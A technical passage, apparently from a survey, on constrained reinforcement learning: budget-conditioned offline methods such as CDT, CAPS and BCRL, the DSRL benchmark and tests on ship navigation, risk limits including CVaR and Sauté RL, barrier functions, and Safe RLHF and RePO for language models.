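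Over ten training runs, BFTQ's reward-cost curve was again close to that of the multiplier policies. Carrara and colleagues report that BFTQ controlled the expected cost better and that its results varied less between runs. The near-equal rewards suggest that sharing one budget among all next states did little harm in these two tasks, since the multiplier policies don't have that restriction. This evidence is indirect, because the network's errors also affect both methods.

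Training one BFTQ model reliably spares the designer the effort of choosing multipliers and storing separate policies, but it does not always reduce computation. In the dialogue task, both methods trained their networks for 5,000 passes over the data in each round, so ten multiplier policies needed ten times as many passes as one BFTQ policy. In the driving task, BFTQ used 5,000 passes per round and each multiplier policy used 400, so ten multiplier policies needed only 4,000 in total, and their networks were smaller. BFTQ also has to calculate a frontier for every recorded step.

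It should also save the test runs needed to match multipliers to budgets. Given the driving result, though, a careful operator would still measure the actual cost at each budget before relying on it. If a budget of 0 gives a cost of 0.1, the budget sets the level of caution only approximately. Carrara and colleagues argue that a budget is easier to interpret than a multiplier, and that remains true because an operator can at least compare the measured 0.1 with the requested 0.

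## Budget-conditioned policies learned from recorded data

Budgeted Fitted-Q learns from recorded steps, but in the maze experiment the agent gathered those steps itself, acting partly at random. This would be too dangerous for an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, a narrow and crowded shipping lane. Ships there broadcast their position, speed and heading, so there are years of records of how experienced captains steer through heavy traffic. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on such records without acting in the environment.

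The agent does no harm while it learns from recorded data, but it can't test its predictions. A network may predict a low cost for a manoeuvre that no captain tried, such as a sharp turn across another ship's bow, and the records contain no data to correct the prediction. Offline methods therefore usually keep the policy close to the recorded actions or use pessimistic estimates for other actions.

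Most of these methods also fix the budget before training. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) gives examples where the budget changes later, such as a crop-spraying drone with a limited battery or a farm whose water allowance varies with the regulations. The methods below instead take the budget as an input.

### Prompting a sequence model

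*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced CDT, which trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict the recorded action at each step. The network bases its prediction on the current state, the last few steps, and the total reward and total cost still to come in the run. These totals are known because the recorded run has already finished.

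An operator gives the trained network a target total reward and a budget, and the network outputs the kind of action that preceded such totals in the data. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the target and the cost just incurred from the budget. Training needs no Q-function or Lagrange multiplier, and one network works for many budgets.

The weakness is that the network learns to match both numbers, although the designer wants the reward as high as possible and the cost merely below a limit. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out what the network would learn from unlimited data. Its probability of taking action a would be

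(recorded probability of a) × (chance of hitting both targets after a) / (overall chance of hitting both targets)

Suppose the records for the car behind the lorry contain equal numbers of trips by each of the four policies, and every trip saves exactly its policy's average time. An operator asks for 6 minutes saved and no collisions. Only the policy that takes any gap saves 6 minutes, and 99,996 out of 100,000 of its trips had no collision. Under this formula, the network imitates those trips, including the ones that avoided a collision by luck, so it takes any gap on every trip. Its expected cost is 4 collisions per 100,000 trips, although the operator asked for none.

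Bai and colleagues concentrate on a different problem, which is that the data may contain few runs that match the prompt. If a share α of recorded runs match it, their bound on how far the results can miss the targets is proportional to

ε(1/α + 2)H²

where H is the number of steps and ε depends on their assumptions about the environment. The bracket is 12 when one run in ten matches and 1,002 when one in a thousand does. Asking for a high reward at a low cost is therefore least reliable when safe, successful runs are rare in the data, which is when an operator would most want help.

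The RCDT method adds a cost penalty with a self-adjusting multiplier, gives more weight to recorded runs that balance reward and cost well, and uses Q-values to favour better actions. In the reported experiments, it consistently improves on earlier methods.

Having several budgets adds a difficulty, because each may call for a different reward target. Ni, You and colleagues (2026, *CORMA*) found that CDT severely violated budgets when several of them changed at once to combinations absent from the data. CORMA trains a separate network for each budget to predict an achievable reward target, then combines the predictions into one target. Ni and colleagues report better results on unseen combinations and 37% less computing time per decision than transformer-based methods.

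### Switching between policies

Chemingui and colleagues' method, CAPS, trains at least two policies on the same records. One maximises reward and ignores cost, and the other minimises cost and ignores reward. Further policies can maximise Q_r − λQ_c for various multipliers λ. At each step, CAPS does the following:

1. Ask every policy for its preferred action.
2. For each action, add the cost so far to the predicted cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. Discard the action if the total exceeds the budget.
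3. Take the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If none remains, take the one with the lowest predicted cost.

With a budget of 40 and a cost so far of 25, CAPS can take a fast action with a predicted cost of 12, because the total would be 37. If the cost so far is 30, the total would be 42, so CAPS has to choose another action.

Chemingui and colleagues prove that the expected total cost from the start is at most β + Tε, provided the cost predictions are exact and some policy can meet the budget. Here β is the budget, T is the number of steps, and ε is the most that chance can change the lowest achievable cost in one step. In a deterministic setting, ε is 0 and the bound equals the budget. But for a car that might crash, one unlucky step can raise the lowest achievable cost from 0 to 1. Over 600 decisions, the bound would then be 600 collisions above the budget.

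Two policies performed nearly as well as four, and eight brought little further improvement. The policies share most of one neural network, which made the cautious policy less conservative and the fast one less risky than when each had its own network.

Another approach uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate examples resembling its training data. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) reports that LSPC, a 2025 method, uses one to approximate the most cautious policy, then trains a second policy to seek reward within the range of actions the autoencoder generates. Constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC), also from 2025, trains a policy (the actor) alongside Q-functions (the critic) that evaluate its actions. It gives an autoencoder the remaining budget as an input and samples from that autoencoder during training.

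### Allowing only actions that fit the budget

The third step of CAPS is flawed because its reward predictions assume that the agent will keep maximising reward regardless of cost. The agent may therefore choose an action for the sake of rewards that it can't collect within the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar's method, Budget-Conditioned Reachability (BCRL), also filters actions by cost, but it learns the reward values with the budget included in the state.

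Let V_min(s) be the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q_min(s, a) the lowest expected cost after taking action a there. Neither depends on the reward or on the policy being trained. BCRL works in three stages:

1. Learn V_min and Q_min from the records, ignoring reward.
2. Allow an action only if Q_min(s, a) ≤ β, where β is the current budget.
3. Find the policy with the highest reward among those that use only allowed actions.

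Because the cost estimates don't change as the policy improves, BCRL avoids the oscillation between policy and multiplier that troubles Lagrangian methods.

After each step, the agent needs a new budget. Exact tracking subtracts the cost just incurred:

β′ = (β − c(s, a))/γ

The division by γ restates the remaining budget from the viewpoint of the next step, where costs have not yet been discounted.

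Suppose the cost is the number of seconds a car spends in the opposite lane, γ is 1, the budget is 6, and the movements of all other vehicles are known. Passing the first lorry takes 4 seconds and leaves a budget of 2. Pulling out again would cost only 1 in the first second, but if the car needs at least 3 seconds in total to pull out and return, Q_min is 3 and BCRL rules it out. Because Q_min includes future cost, the car is never in the opposite lane with too little budget to return.

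In a deterministic setting, this filter enforces the budget without excluding any deterministic policy that meets it. The remaining budget never becomes negative, so the total cost can't exceed the starting budget. Any deterministic policy that stays within the starting budget uses only actions the filter allows.

### Why exact tracking fails when outcomes are random

Suppose again that the cost is collisions, with a budget of 2 per 100,000 trips, and that the car runs a 2 in 100,000 risk of collision each time it overtakes a lorry. The first overtake just fits the budget. Exact tracking subtracts only the collisions that happen, not the risks taken, so if the car gets past safely, the budget is still 2 and the car may overtake the next lorry as well. On a road with ten lorries, it can overtake all of them, at an expected cost of about 20 collisions per 100,000 trips.

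Brahmanage and Kumar's soft update charges for the risk instead:

β′ = V_min(s′) + (β − Q_min(s, a))/γ

The bracketed term is the slack, the budget left after setting aside the lowest expected cost of the chosen action. In each next state s′, the agent receives the slack plus the lowest expected cost from s′.

In the example, the first overtaking manoeuvre leaves no slack. If the car gets past safely, V_min and the new budget are both 0, so the car stays behind the second lorry. If it crashes, V_min and the new budget are both 1, provided we count the cost of the collision at the next step. The new budget still averages 2 per 100,000 over both outcomes.

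This balance holds in general. Substituting the Bellman equation for Q_min gives

c(s, a) + γ × (average of β′) = β

so the cost now plus the discounted average of the next budgets equals the current budget. Boutilier and Lu's BMDP has to satisfy a similar constraint, but there the agent chooses how to divide the budget among the next states. The soft update fixes the division by formula, which saves the agent a difficult calculation and works with continuous states.

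Runs that start in different states also need different budgets. A run that starts in s₀ gets a starting budget of V_min(s₀) + β − (average of V_min over all starting states), which is its own minimum plus the same slack as every other run.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Brahmanage and Kumar assume that V_min and Q_min are exact and that β is at least the average of V_min over the starting states. For any policy that uses only allowed actions and the soft update, they prove that:

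- the agent always has at least one allowed action
- from any state it reaches, its expected future cost is within its current budget
- its expected cost from the start, J_c, is at most β.

The result holds even for a policy that earns very little reward, because safety depends only on the filter. The filter limits only the expected cost, so individual runs can still exceed the budget.

#### Why the soft update can be over-cautious

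Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that when outcomes are random, the filter may exclude policies that would have met the budget. The running examples show two ways this can happen.

First, the filter tests each action separately, so the agent can't offset an occasional high-cost action with low-cost ones. The car behind a single lorry therefore loses as much time as it does when a designer rules out mixtures, which is 10 seconds per trip at β = 2 and 2 minutes at β = 0.5. For β = 2, an operator could restore the best mixture by choosing each trip's starting budget at random, with a two-thirds chance of 1 and a one-third chance of 4.

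Second, the soft update gives every next state the same slack, whether or not the agent can use it. In the earlier example, where roadworks send half of all trips over a mountain pass, the unavoidable cost averages 1.5 and the budget is 2, so every trip gets a slack of 0.5. Trips over the pass may have no use for it. On the ordinary road, overtaking in long gaps requires a slack of 1, so a slack of 0.5 saves no time. The best plan gives the ordinary-road trips a slack of 1 and saves 4 minutes.

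Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL in a grid world simple enough for a linear programme to find the optimum. BCRL stayed within budget, but its return was slightly below the optimum when moves often had unintended results. The gap disappeared as moves became more predictable.

They also extend BCRL to several budgets by allowing only actions that fit every one of them. The agent may then have no allowed action, even if each budget can be met separately. Suppose a lorry brakes ahead of the car while a van follows close behind. Braking minimises the risk of hitting the lorry, but continuing minimises the risk of being hit by the van, so there may be no action that keeps both risks within budget.

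### Training BCRL on records

BCRL can use most offline methods to learn its values. Brahmanage and Kumar chose implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates the value of the best recorded actions without evaluating unrecorded ones. It does this by penalising errors more in one direction than the other, which pushes the reward estimate up towards the best outcomes in the data and the cost estimate down towards the lowest-cost ones.

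The records contain no budgets, so BCRL adds them. For each recorded step, it draws a random budget between Q_min(s, a) and the maximum possible cost, then calculates the next budget. A step with a Q_min of 3 can therefore serve as an example only for budgets of 3 or more. The policy learns by imitating these examples, with more weight on actions that bring more reward. Training took 7 to 18 minutes per task on one graphics card, while several other methods can take two to three hours.

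The tested program differs from the one in the theorem, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments, which test whether the approach works in practice. When it runs, the program uses neither an explicit filter nor the soft update. Brahmanage and Kumar found that they didn't need the filter because imitating only actions that fit the budget was enough. Instead of the soft update, the program subtracts the actual cost so far from the operator's budget, spreads the remainder evenly over the remaining steps, and converts the result into a discounted total. With 20 left in the budget, 1,000 steps to go and γ = 0.99, the policy receives a budget of about 2.

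The cost estimates also have to be accurate. When Brahmanage and Kumar stopped training them at 20% of the usual length, the cost rose from 0.50 to 2.79 times the budget in the CarCircle1 task and from 0.53 to 2.49 times in CarCircle2. Their description of the effect as minor fits most of the other tasks they tested, but not these two.

### The 38-task benchmark

Researchers compare these methods on DSRL, a public collection of recorded runs from 38 simulated tasks. Of these, 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym, where robots run or circle, and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. Brahmanage and Kumar took CDT's results from published work and ran the other methods themselves, with three random seeds and 20 test runs at each of three budgets. The budgets were 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere.

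The benchmark divides each cost by the budget, so a normalised cost above 1 means the policy went over budget. A normalised reward of 0 is the lowest return in the benchmark's reference data, and 1 is the highest. For each method, the table gives the number of tasks in which its average cost was within budget, and its average results on the nine driving tasks, with standard deviations.

| Method | Tasks within budget (of 38) | MetaDrive reward | MetaDrive cost |
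|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 38 | 0.69 ± 0.16 | 0.81 ± 0.27 |
| CAPS | 34 | 0.38 ± 0.34 | 0.54 ± 0.69 |
| CCAC | 22 | −0.06 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.06 |
| CDT | 21 | 0.42 ± 0.31 | 0.80 ± 0.61 |
| LSPC | 20 | 0.74 ± 0.13 | 1.24 ± 0.89 |

BCRL was the only method that stayed within budget on every task, and on 16 of them it earned the highest reward of any method within budget. On the driving tasks, LSPC earned slightly more than BCRL but went over budget on seven of the nine. CAPS used about half its budget and earned little more than half of BCRL's reward. CCAC had a low cost on the driving tasks, but its reward was below the bottom of the scale, so the low cost doesn't indicate skill. In Safety-Gymnasium, CCAC's cost averaged more than three times the budget.

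"Within budget" is a lenient standard here because it refers to an average over three budgets. A policy with normalised costs of 1.6 at the tightest budget and 0.6 and 0.5 at the other two would pass with an average of 0.9. The methods are least reliable when the budget is tightest. Chemingui and colleagues tested one budget level at a time. At budgets of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, which are half the smallest in the standard test, CAPS stayed within budget on only 18 of the 38 tasks, and CDT on 11. At budgets of 80 and 40, CAPS did so on 33 tasks.

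The results also vary widely. In PointButton1, a navigation task, BCRL's normalised cost averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10. Since costs can't be negative, some of those results must have been far above 1.

LSPC's high costs on the driving tasks depend partly on when training stops. The table uses the final policy from each method. Brahmanage and Kumar also trained LSPC for longer, tested it at regular intervals and kept the best version, as its developers had done. LSPC was then within budget on all nine driving tasks, with an average reward of 0.72 and a cost of 0.40, both better than BCRL's. But choosing the best version requires repeated trials in the environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

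The same objection applies to BCRL's settings. Brahmanage and Kumar chose them by manual experiment and automated search, with different values for each group of tasks. In BallRun, changing one setting in the reward estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 raised the normalised cost from 0.07 to 3.30, which a designer with no simulator could not discover safely.

Brahmanage and Kumar also chose between two versions of BCRL, using exact tracking during training for MetaDrive and the soft update for the other tasks. Both versions stayed within budget on average in all 38 tasks. On MetaDrive, the soft version was much more cautious, with a reward of 0.48 and a cost of 0.52, compared with 0.69 and 0.81 for the exact version. In theory the two updates are identical when outcomes are deterministic, which Brahmanage and Kumar assume is true of MetaDrive. The difference probably comes from errors in the learned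 cost estimates, which affect the soft update more directly.

### Ships in the Singapore Strait

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained the methods on two years of ship movements in a busy part of the Singapore Strait. The data contain about 125,000 tanker and cargo-ship routes, with a position every 10 seconds. In the simulator, the agent steers one ship while the others repeat their recorded movements. It earns a reward of 100 for coming within 200 metres of its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for each step spent within 555 metres of another vessel. The tests used the most crowded fifth of the situations, with three seeds and 100 runs per seed.

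| Ship controlled by | Success rate | Share of time close to another ship | Average distance from the captain's route (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captain | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |
| BCRL | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.03 | 52 ± 11 |
| CAPS | 0.73 ± 0.16 | 0.23 ± 0.05 | 87 ± 20 |
| LSPC | 0.23 ± 0.10 | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 252 ± 23 |
| CCAC | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 371 ± 27 |

BCRL reached its destination most often and stayed closest to the captains' routes, and it spent slightly less time near other ships than the captains did. CCAC had the lowest cost but never reached its destination. Its average speed was 21 metres per second, which is nearly five times the captains' average and implausible for a tanker.

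BCRL's advantage over CAPS is less certain. CAPS's success rate was 15 percentage points lower, but it varied by about as much between runs, and three seeds are too few to tell whether the difference is real. CAPS also spent less time close to other ships, 23% against BCRL's 26%, though this difference is within the spread.

The other ships in this simulator can't react to the agent, whereas a real captain might change course to avoid it or be forced into another ship's path. The results include only one set of figures for each method, so they don't show whether a smaller budget would make the agent keep further from other ships.

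## Limits on more than the average cost

All the budgets so far limit the expected cost, but policies with the same expected cost can have very different costs on individual runs. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds a car spends in the opposite lane, with a budget of 6 seconds per trip. Policy X, which spends 6 seconds there on every trip, meets the budget exactly. So does policy Y, which spends none on 98% of trips and 300 seconds on the other 2%.

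| Seconds in the opposite lane | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all trips | 6 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 42 |
| Share of trips above 60 seconds | 0% | 2% |
| Average over the worst 5% of trips | 6 | 120 |
| Longest time on any trip | 6 | 300 |

The worst 5% of Y's trips are the 2% with 300 seconds and another 3% with none, so they average 300 × 2/5 = 120 seconds.

When costs can't be negative, a limit on the average cost also slightly limits how often extreme runs can happen. If more than 2% of trips had 300 seconds or more, those trips alone would push the average above 6 seconds. Policy Y has exactly 2% of its trips in this range, the most the budget allows.

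Limiting the average cost is enough when the cost is 1 for a collision that ends the run and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, because the expected cost is then the probability of a collision. A budget of 2 collisions per 100,000 trips limits the average chance of a collision per trip to 0.00002. That probability, p, also determines the variance, which is p(1 − p), and the average cost over the worst 5% of trips, which is 20p when p is below 5%, so limiting those as well would add nothing. This no longer holds if a run can include several collisions, or if the cost measures time, energy or damage.

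### Variance limits, chance constraints and CVaR

A variance limit restricts how widely the total cost spreads around its average. Combined with a limit on the average, it also restricts how often extreme runs occur. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of runs with a cost at least k standard deviations above the average is at most 1/(1 + k²). With an average of 6 seconds and a standard deviation of 10 seconds, at most about 0.12% of trips could reach 300 seconds.

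A limit on variance also penalises unusually low costs. Suppose policy Z spends 6 seconds in the opposite lane on half of its trips and none on the rest. It never spends longer there than X, but its variance is 9 while X's is 0. A variance limit of 5 would therefore allow X and rule out Z.

A chance constraint limits the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold, for example "no more than 1% of trips above 60 seconds". Policy Y breaks this limit. The constraint is easy to explain and check, but it doesn't measure how far a run exceeds the threshold. If the limit were 2% of trips, Y would pass even if its bad trips lasted 3,000 seconds instead of 300.

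Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst given share of runs. For the worst 5%, Y's CVaR is 120 seconds, and it would rise to 1,200 if the bad trips had a cost of 3,000 seconds each. A CVaR limit of 60 seconds implies that at most 5% of trips exceed 60 seconds, since otherwise the worst 5% would all be above 60. But CVaR is still an average within the tail, so a policy with 300 seconds on 1% of trips and none on the rest meets this limit, with a CVaR of exactly 60.

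*Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) treats several limits as special cases of one formula, which ranks runs by cost and takes a weighted average of those costs. Equal weights on all runs give the expected cost, equal weights on only the worst share give CVaR, and putting all the weight on the worst run gives a limit on every run.

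### Charging for a run's total

A constrained MDP can't directly apply chance constraints or limits on variance or CVaR, because these depend on the total cost of a run, while the MDP's cost at each step depends only on the current state and action. One solution is to add the running total to the state, assign a single cost at the end of the run based on that total, and limit its expected value.

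| Limit | Charge after a run with total cost C | Limit on the expected charge |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at most v | (C − m)² | v |
| Probability of exceeding a threshold at most δ | 1 if C exceeds the threshold, otherwise 0 | δ |
| CVaR of the worst 5% at most β | max(0, C − ν)/0.05 | β − ν |

The algorithm has to search for m and ν, which are not known in advance. The best m is the average cost, which makes the expected charge equal to the variance. For CVaR, the best ν is a cost that separates the worst 5% of runs from the rest. For policy Y, ν = 0 works, and the charge is then 300/0.05 = 6,000 on 2% of trips, which averages 120. Once m or ν is fixed, the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP, which the linear programme or a Lagrange multiplier can solve.

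Including the running total of cost in the state makes the set of states larger. If totals are whole seconds from 0 to 300, there are 301 copies of each original state. If costs are measured more finely, the number of possible totals can double with every decision.

This growth reflects the difficulty of the problem itself. Suppose the traffic on a car's route is known in advance, and passing each lorry saves a known number of minutes but takes a known number of seconds in the opposite lane. If the limit on time in that lane applies to the average over trips, the greedy procedure used for budgeted MDPs finds the best plan, in which the car may pass the last lorry it selects on only some trips. If the limit applies to every trip, choosing which lorries to pass is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

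The problem is still hard under a chance constraint. If 5% of trips may exceed the threshold, the best plan ignores it on 5% of trips, passing every lorry, and solves the knapsack problem for the other 95%. It uses the whole 5% allowance, just as an optimal policy under an average budget uses the whole budget. Combining a variance limit of zero with a limit on the average is equally hard, because every trip must then have the same cost, and that cost must be within the limit. Rounding times to whole seconds makes all these problems manageable, with small errors.

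### What a tail limit costs in reward

Yang and colleagues point out that even the optimal policy of a constrained MDP can exceed its budget in individual runs. They also use a small ten-step problem to show how much reward the agent loses under a stricter limit. With no limit, the agent earns a reward of 25 and incurs a cost of 25. The table gives its best reward when the budget is 15, for policies that ignore the cost so far and for policies that respond to it.

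| The budget of 15 applies to | Policy ignores cost so far | Policy responds to cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all runs | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| The average of the worst 50% | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| The average of the worst 10% | 9.40 | 13.93 |

An agent that tracks its cost so far can take risks while the total is low and stop when it is high, so limiting the cost of the worst 10% of runs reduces its reward by only 7%. An agent that doesn't track the total has to be cautious on every run, which reduces its reward by 37%.

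Yang and colleagues' method, RAC, gives the policy a rank instead of the total cost so far. A rank of 0.9 means the agent has reached its present state at a higher cost than 90% of runs. One network learns the distribution of past costs and another learns the distribution of future costs. RAC uses both to turn the limit on the whole run into a limit at each state, which it enforces with a multiplier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this conversion may sacrifice some reward.

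RAC was compared with WCSAC, an earlier method for CVaR limits, on two Safety Gym tasks. The target was to keep the average cost of the worst 10% of runs at or below 25.

| Task | WCSAC reward | WCSAC cost of worst 10% | RAC reward | RAC cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 4.1 | 25.0 ± 20.6 | −3.7 | 20.0 ± 3.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 5.1 | 46.2 ± 37.7 | −28.8 | 13.0 ± 0.8 |

RAC stayed within the limit in both tasks, but its negative rewards suggest that the robots made little progress towards their goals. In CarGoal1 it also used only about half of its budget. The learning method, rather than the limit, probably caused much of the lost reward, since little reward was lost in the ten-step problem.

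Yang and colleagues also ran tests on a simulated data centre that has to finish jobs quickly while keeping its servers' computing expense within a hard limit. PPO-Lagrangian, which limits only the average expense, had a violation rate of 46%. RAC reduced this to 12% but earned a lower reward, −639 compared with −561 for PPO-Lagrangian.

### A limit on every run

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, require the total cost to stay within budget with probability one, or "almost surely". Their method changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm as it is:

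1. Add the remaining budget z to the state, starting at z = β.
2. After each step, subtract the cost just incurred, using the same exact tracking as BCRL.
3. As long as z is at least 0, give the usual reward. Once z is negative, give a penalty of n at every step instead.

Exact tracking failed for expected cost, but it is correct here because the limit applies to the costs that actually occur.

Sootla and colleagues prove that the changed problem obeys a Bellman equation for any finite n, and that its optimal values approach those for an infinite penalty as n grows. With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy meets the budget with probability one if some policy can. A finite penalty does not guarantee this. For example, if the total penalty for exceeding the budget is equivalent to 1,000 minutes, a 1 in 1,000 risk of exceeding it adds an average penalty of 1 minute, so the agent accepts that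 risk to save 2 minutes.

n is hard to choose. In a double-pendulum balancing task, raising n to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems. Yang and colleagues tried three penalties in a simulated drone task. Every run had violations with the two smaller penalties and none did with the largest, but the reward then fell to −128, compared with −28 for RAC.

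The double-pendulum task also shows that a limit on average cost can let individual runs go over budget even when the environment has no randomness. CPO and a Lagrangian method met the budget on average by exceeding it from some starting positions and staying well under it from others. Sauté RL applied the same limit to every starting position. In Safety Gym, only a few of its runs exceeded the budget, while the other two methods exceeded it regularly, but Sauté RL earned a lower average reward.

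The budget only sets the starting value of z, so Sauté RL can also train one policy for many budgets. Sootla and colleagues drew starting budgets between 5 and 100 during training, then tested the policy with budgets of 40 and 80. It stayed within these budgets more reliably than policies trained only with a budget of 60.

A limit on every run can make the agent extremely cautious. If the cost is the number of collisions, any budget below 1 keeps the car behind the lorry forever. If the cost is time in the opposite lane, the car has to plan for the slowest possible overtake, even if that happens once in a million trips. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is too restrictive for some applications. The limit also doesn't prevent violations during training.

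### A limit at every step

Even a limit on every run doesn't control when the cost occurs. A car allowed 6 seconds in the opposite lane could use them directly in front of an oncoming van. A limit at every step is a condition that must always hold, such as keeping at least 50 metres from oncoming traffic. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) likewise defines safety as never entering a set of unsafe states.

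The agent has to look ahead to meet such a condition. A car may still be 60 metres from a van when it is too late to return to its lane. The safe region therefore includes only states from which some policy can keep the condition true indefinitely. A barrier function is a formula or neural network that marks the boundary of this region. Many methods use it as a filter, replacing an action that would cross the boundary with the nearest one that wouldn't.

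The guarantee covers every moment, but only if the boundary is correct. Kushwaha and Biron note that the filter may find no acceptable action or may leave the agent in a deadlock. They add that a boundary learned by a neural network may be wrong in unfamiliar states, and that the methods are hard to scale to systems with many variables or incomplete observations.

Filters can also make an agent jerky if its policy keeps heading for the boundary and the filter keeps turning it back. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by building safety into the values from which the agent chooses its actions. The agent needs a safety margin in every state, such as the distance to oncoming traffic minus 50 metres. It learns a safety value for each action, roughly the smallest margin it will have from then on. Leaving out some terms for discounting, the joint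 value of an action is the smaller of two numbers:

- the reward now plus the expected joint value of the next state
- K times the safety value.

An action's joint value is the smaller of its reward value and K times its safety value. If pulling out would eventually bring the car too close to the van, its safety value is negative, and so is its joint value, however much time it saves. Staying behind has a positive safety value, and rewards are never negative, so its joint value is at least zero and the car stays behind. A large K keeps the safety value from affecting the choice among safe actions. If an overtake is worth 6 and has a safety margin of 2, its joint value is only 2 when K = 1, and the car might prefer a slower manoeuvre with a larger margin. When K = 10, the scaled margin is 20, so the joint value is 6.

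The paper gives a sufficient value for K:

K = (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)δ)

where R is the largest reward at one step and δ is the smallest safety value that any safe policy of the relevant kind has. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, K is 1,010. As δ approaches 0, K grows without limit.

The agent learns both values at once, updating the safety value faster so that it keeps up with the changing policy. The paper proves that, for a finite set of states, learning converges to the highest reward any safe policy can achieve. The proof assumes that learning eventually stays close to a set of safe solutions, and that every action with some chance of leaving the safe region has a clearly negative safety value.

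The second assumption is strong, because the safety value averages over possible next states. If an action leads to a margin of 10 metres with 99% probability and −10 metres otherwise, the average is 9.8, and the action looks safe. The theorem therefore does not cover many rare failures.

A neural-network version, JointSAC, learned 11 simulated control tasks while a second policy tried to push it into unsafe states. The table gives average rewards for four of the tasks, with average costs in brackets.

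| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker2d | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Ant with speed limit, version 1 | 941 (0.00) | 633 (0.00) | 63 (1.03) | 582 (0.97) |
| HalfCheetah with speed limit, version 1 | 2,238 (0.00) | 1,152 (0.00) | 2,296 (0.36) | 1,687 (0.47) |

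JointSAC's average cost did not exceed 0.03 in any of the 11 tasks. A baseline earned more return in five of them, but in four of those five that baseline's average cost was at least 0.12.

The comparison shows little about average limits themselves. The Lagrangian methods had a budget of 0, and when costs can't be negative, an average of 0 requires every run to have zero cost. The methods failed by exceeding that budget. Each result comes from 1,500 test runs, and even if the runs were independent and none failed, they would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 500. The paper also acknowledges that neural networks break the theoretical guarantee, that K needs tuning by hand, and that a suitable margin may be hard to define outside a simulator.

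### Averages over prompts in language-model training

The same averaging problem arises when developers train language models to be both helpful and harmless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers have people compare a model's answers, train a reward model to predict their preferences, and then train the language model to score highly on it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to turn this into a constrained problem, in which each prompt is a starting state and each answer is a run.

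Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A reward model learned from the helpfulness judgements, and a cost model learned from harmlessness comparisons and from labels that marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and safe answers negative scores.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost over prompts and answers instead. They included an adjustable safety allowance in this limit and used a Lagrange multiplier to keep to it.

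Three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, cut the share of test answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. Both crowdworkers and GPT-4 also rated the final model as more helpful. The method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed penalty weights. The reduction in harm isn't due to the constraint alone, because researchers also attacked the model before the second and third rounds and added to the training data the prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

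A limit on average cost is much weaker when costs can be negative. In the driving example, a car can't spend less than zero seconds in the opposite lane, so a budget of 0 would rule out any time there. In Safe RLHF, very safe answers have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a budget of 0 even though the second answer is harmful.

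They also trained a model whose average cost was below 0 even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, because the model already met that limit.

#### Counting only the harmful answers

Peng and colleagues' correction, RePO, replaces every negative cost with 0 before averaging. The two answers above then have costs of 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 is over budget. The average can be 0 only if no answer is harmful. During training, RePO scores safe answers only on helpfulness and adds a penalty for harmful ones. The penalty's weight grows while harmful answers remain, up to a fixed maximum.

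The next table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two starting models. The cost-model and GPT-4 percentages come from largely different sets of prompts, so they are not directly comparable.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
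| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

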